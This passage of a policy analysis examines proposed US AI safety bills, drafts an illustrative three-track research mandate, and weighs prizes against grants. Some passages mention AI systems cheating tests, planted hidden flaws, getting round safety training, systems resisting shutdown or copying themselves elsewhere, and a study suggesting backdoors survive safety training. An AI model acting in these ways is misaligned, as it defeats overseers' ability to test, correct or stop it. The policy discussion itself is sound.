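The sponsors do not present research as a main purpose either. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, transparency, civil penalties and emergency powers. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a ban, a pause on advanced development, a new federal agency and prison terms of up to 20 years, but no research programme. The full texts of these bills could contain smaller research provisions.

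All of these bills would rely on methods that researchers have not perfected. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would have private organizations assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to make that comparison with confidence, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed.

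Under the July version, an organization would have to explain how its assessment methods would keep pace with new models, and it would lose its licence if technology made them obsolete. This is a good rule for retiring bad tests, but it does not provide replacements. Assessors could use their fees to pay for some of the research needed to develop better tests, though they would have little reason to fund basic work that their competitors could use.

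The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources used to develop models. To enforce a limit on capabilities, CAISI would have to measure them reliably, but a set of tests can become too easy for the newest models within months.

### Rewriting one bill as a multi-track mandate

H.R. 6402 is short enough to show what a multi-track mandate would add. The text below is an illustration, not taken from any actual bill, and replaces H.R. 6402's order to set up a grant programme for safe AI.

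> (1) The Director of the National Science Foundation shall fund at least three research tracks at once, each aiming to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm that their developers did not intend. (2) One track shall develop methods that work even when people cannot reliably judge a system's answers, another shall develop methods that do not rely on what a system writes about its own reasoning, and a third shall develop ways to limit the harm from a system whose training has failed. No project may count towards more than one track. (3) Each track shall receive at least 20 percent of each year's money. In each of the first two years, the Director shall reserve a further 25 percent for a second competition, open to new approaches, in the third year. (4) The National Academy of Sciences shall publish a test for each track before the Director makes any award, and shall report the results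 to Congress every year. It may replace a test if it publishes the new one before any team takes it. (5) The Director may close a track only after the Academy has reported on it and the Director has published reasons. The Director shall open a replacement within six months. (6) Large AI developers shall give funded teams secure access to their most capable models. (7) There is appropriated $100 million for each of fiscal years 2028 through 2032, to remain available until spent.

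"Not less than three" adapts wording from the 1996 chemical weapons law, and "at the same time" stops the agency from trying the tracks one after another. The clause leaves out "to the maximum extent practicable", which weakened the rules for the hydrogen hubs.

Paragraph 2 defines each track by a condition under which its methods must still work, so Congress would not have to guess which techniques will look promising in 2030. For example, interpretability research could qualify for the track that cannot use written reasoning, and so could a method nobody has invented yet. Without the paragraph's last sentence, the agency could claim that one project met all three conditions. The tracks might still share a weakness that the law does not mention, such as relying on the same AI model to run their experiments.

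The budget floor guarantees each track $20 million a year. In each of the first two years, the agency would also set aside $25 million for the second competition, leaving $15 million for whichever track was doing best. The second competition would have $50 million, and teams that missed the first could enter it. A higher floor would protect unpopular tracks better but leave less for promising ones.

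Here the Academy would evaluate instead of running the grants, so it would not be judging its own programme. It could update the tests as models improve, but could not rewrite a test after seeing the results. This would not settle what the tests should be, and a poor test could make the Academy's evaluations nearly useless.

Under paragraph 5, an agency could still end a track that progress had overtaken, as ARIA did in Britain, but only after someone outside the agency had reviewed the decision. The duty to open a replacement keeps the number of tracks at three, but it could force the agency to fund a weak proposal if no good one met the condition within six months.

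Companies would probably resist paragraph 6 the most. It has a partial precedent in section 311 of the Great American AI Act draft, which would require large developers to give certain open-source software maintainers access to AI models for security work. Safety researchers would often need deeper access, including to unreleased models, so the government would have to set strict security rules.

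The last paragraph provides funding, which H.R. 6402 does not. House rules generally bar appropriations in a bill of this kind, so supporters would have to get the rule waived or put the money in an appropriations act. The amount matches what the draft Great American AI Act would have authorized for CAISI each year. The clause would protect the three tracks but not any particular team's grant.

### Prizes or grants

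Prizes are popular in these bills partly because the government pays only for success. This saves less than it seems to. In the earlier example, seven independent tracks each cost 5 and had a 20% chance of success, so grants for all seven cost 35. Suppose that the government offers one prize instead, and that each successful team has an equal chance of winning it. There is a 79% chance that at least one team succeeds, which gives each team an 11.3% chance of the prize. The prize must be worth about 44 for a team to break even on average:

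5 ÷ 0.113 ≈ 44

The government would have a 79% chance of paying 44, for an expected cost of 35, the same as with grants. Teams that could afford to spend 5 on an 11% chance of being paid might also want a larger prize for taking that risk, which would make the prize more expensive than grants.

A prize also requires an agreed test of success, which AI safety lacks for its most important question. If the test is unreliable, the government may reward a method that does not work. Suppose that 20 of 100 methods work and pass the test, but the test also passes 30% of the 80 that do not work. Then 44 methods pass, and 24 of them, more than half, do not work. If the test passed only 5% of the methods that do not work, that number would fall to 4.

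Prizes can make this problem worse because the money depends on passing the test, which gives teams a reason to design their methods around it or to use AI systems that cheat. A grant pays for the research itself, so reviewers can question a surprising result and change the test before anyone has won anything. Grant holders also want good results to get their next grant, but less depends on one measurement.

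Grants have a serious weakness too. Reviewers have to choose the teams in advance, and they may prefer well-known laboratories and familiar ideas. An amateur with an odd idea can enter a prize competition without first persuading a committee, provided they can afford to do the work. Shared computing, such as the National AI Research Resource, would let more people compete.

Some safety problems already have endpoints clear enough for a prize. Organizers could take ten copies of a model, toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden flaw in it, and ask teams to identify the altered copies. A team that guessed would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sorting all ten correctly. A prize could also reward anyone who gets round a model's safety training, or who writes a formal proof that a computer can check. These prizes would reward real skills without showing that a highly capable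 system is safe in general.

For the larger question, it would make more sense to start with grants, including grants to design better tests. The Great American AI Act draft does something similar for benchmarks that measure how well AI can automate people's work. Under section 245, NIST would run a prize competition for these benchmarks and could also give grants to help design and validate them. Section 422 has no equivalent for safety. It would require the White House office to publish measures of success for each prize, but it does not specify what to do if good measures do not exist.

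### Whether rules matter more than research money

Many advocates of AI safety are asking Congress for rules first. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute demanded "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also asked for compulsory independent audits. It argued that companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models and cannot be trusted to set their own rules.

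There is a good case for putting rules first. Rules can make companies use safety methods they would otherwise ignore, and a power to block a dangerous model can protect people when no safety method works. The current alternative is a weak accord that the heads of several leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

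Research money could become an excuse for avoiding rules, because a member of Congress who votes to fund research can claim to have acted on AI safety without upsetting any company. The House science committee approved the CAISI and research computing bills with no votes against them. The FRONTIER Act, which contained the draft's safety rules, had still not had a hearing in September. This does not prove that the research bills delayed the rules, since they went to different committees and the rules were always going to be more controversial.

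However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a proposed federal framework, argues that a requirement to assess models would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to apply it. CAISI would need enough staff and good enough tools to keep up with every major release. Hiring would meet part of that need, but better tools require research.

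Some proposed rules also depend on solving a technical problem that is still open. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, with detailed rules due 90 days after it became law. Shutdown is straightforward for a system running in one company's data centres but much harder if the system resists or has copied itself elsewhere, and a fine of $20 million a day would not give the company a way to do it.

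Congress can afford both research funding and rules for AI companies. Even $100 million a year for research is far less than AI companies spend, and the companies would bear most of the cost of complying with the rules. Legislators' time is more limited. If Congress could pass only one AI safety bill in 2027, a power to stop dangerous models would probably do more good in the short term than a new grant programme. But that power would work only while governments were willing to use it, and researchers would need that time to find ways to make the models safe to release.

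Even the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would depend heavily on research. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set clear rules. The agency would then supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues suggests that standard safety training may not be enough to remove them.
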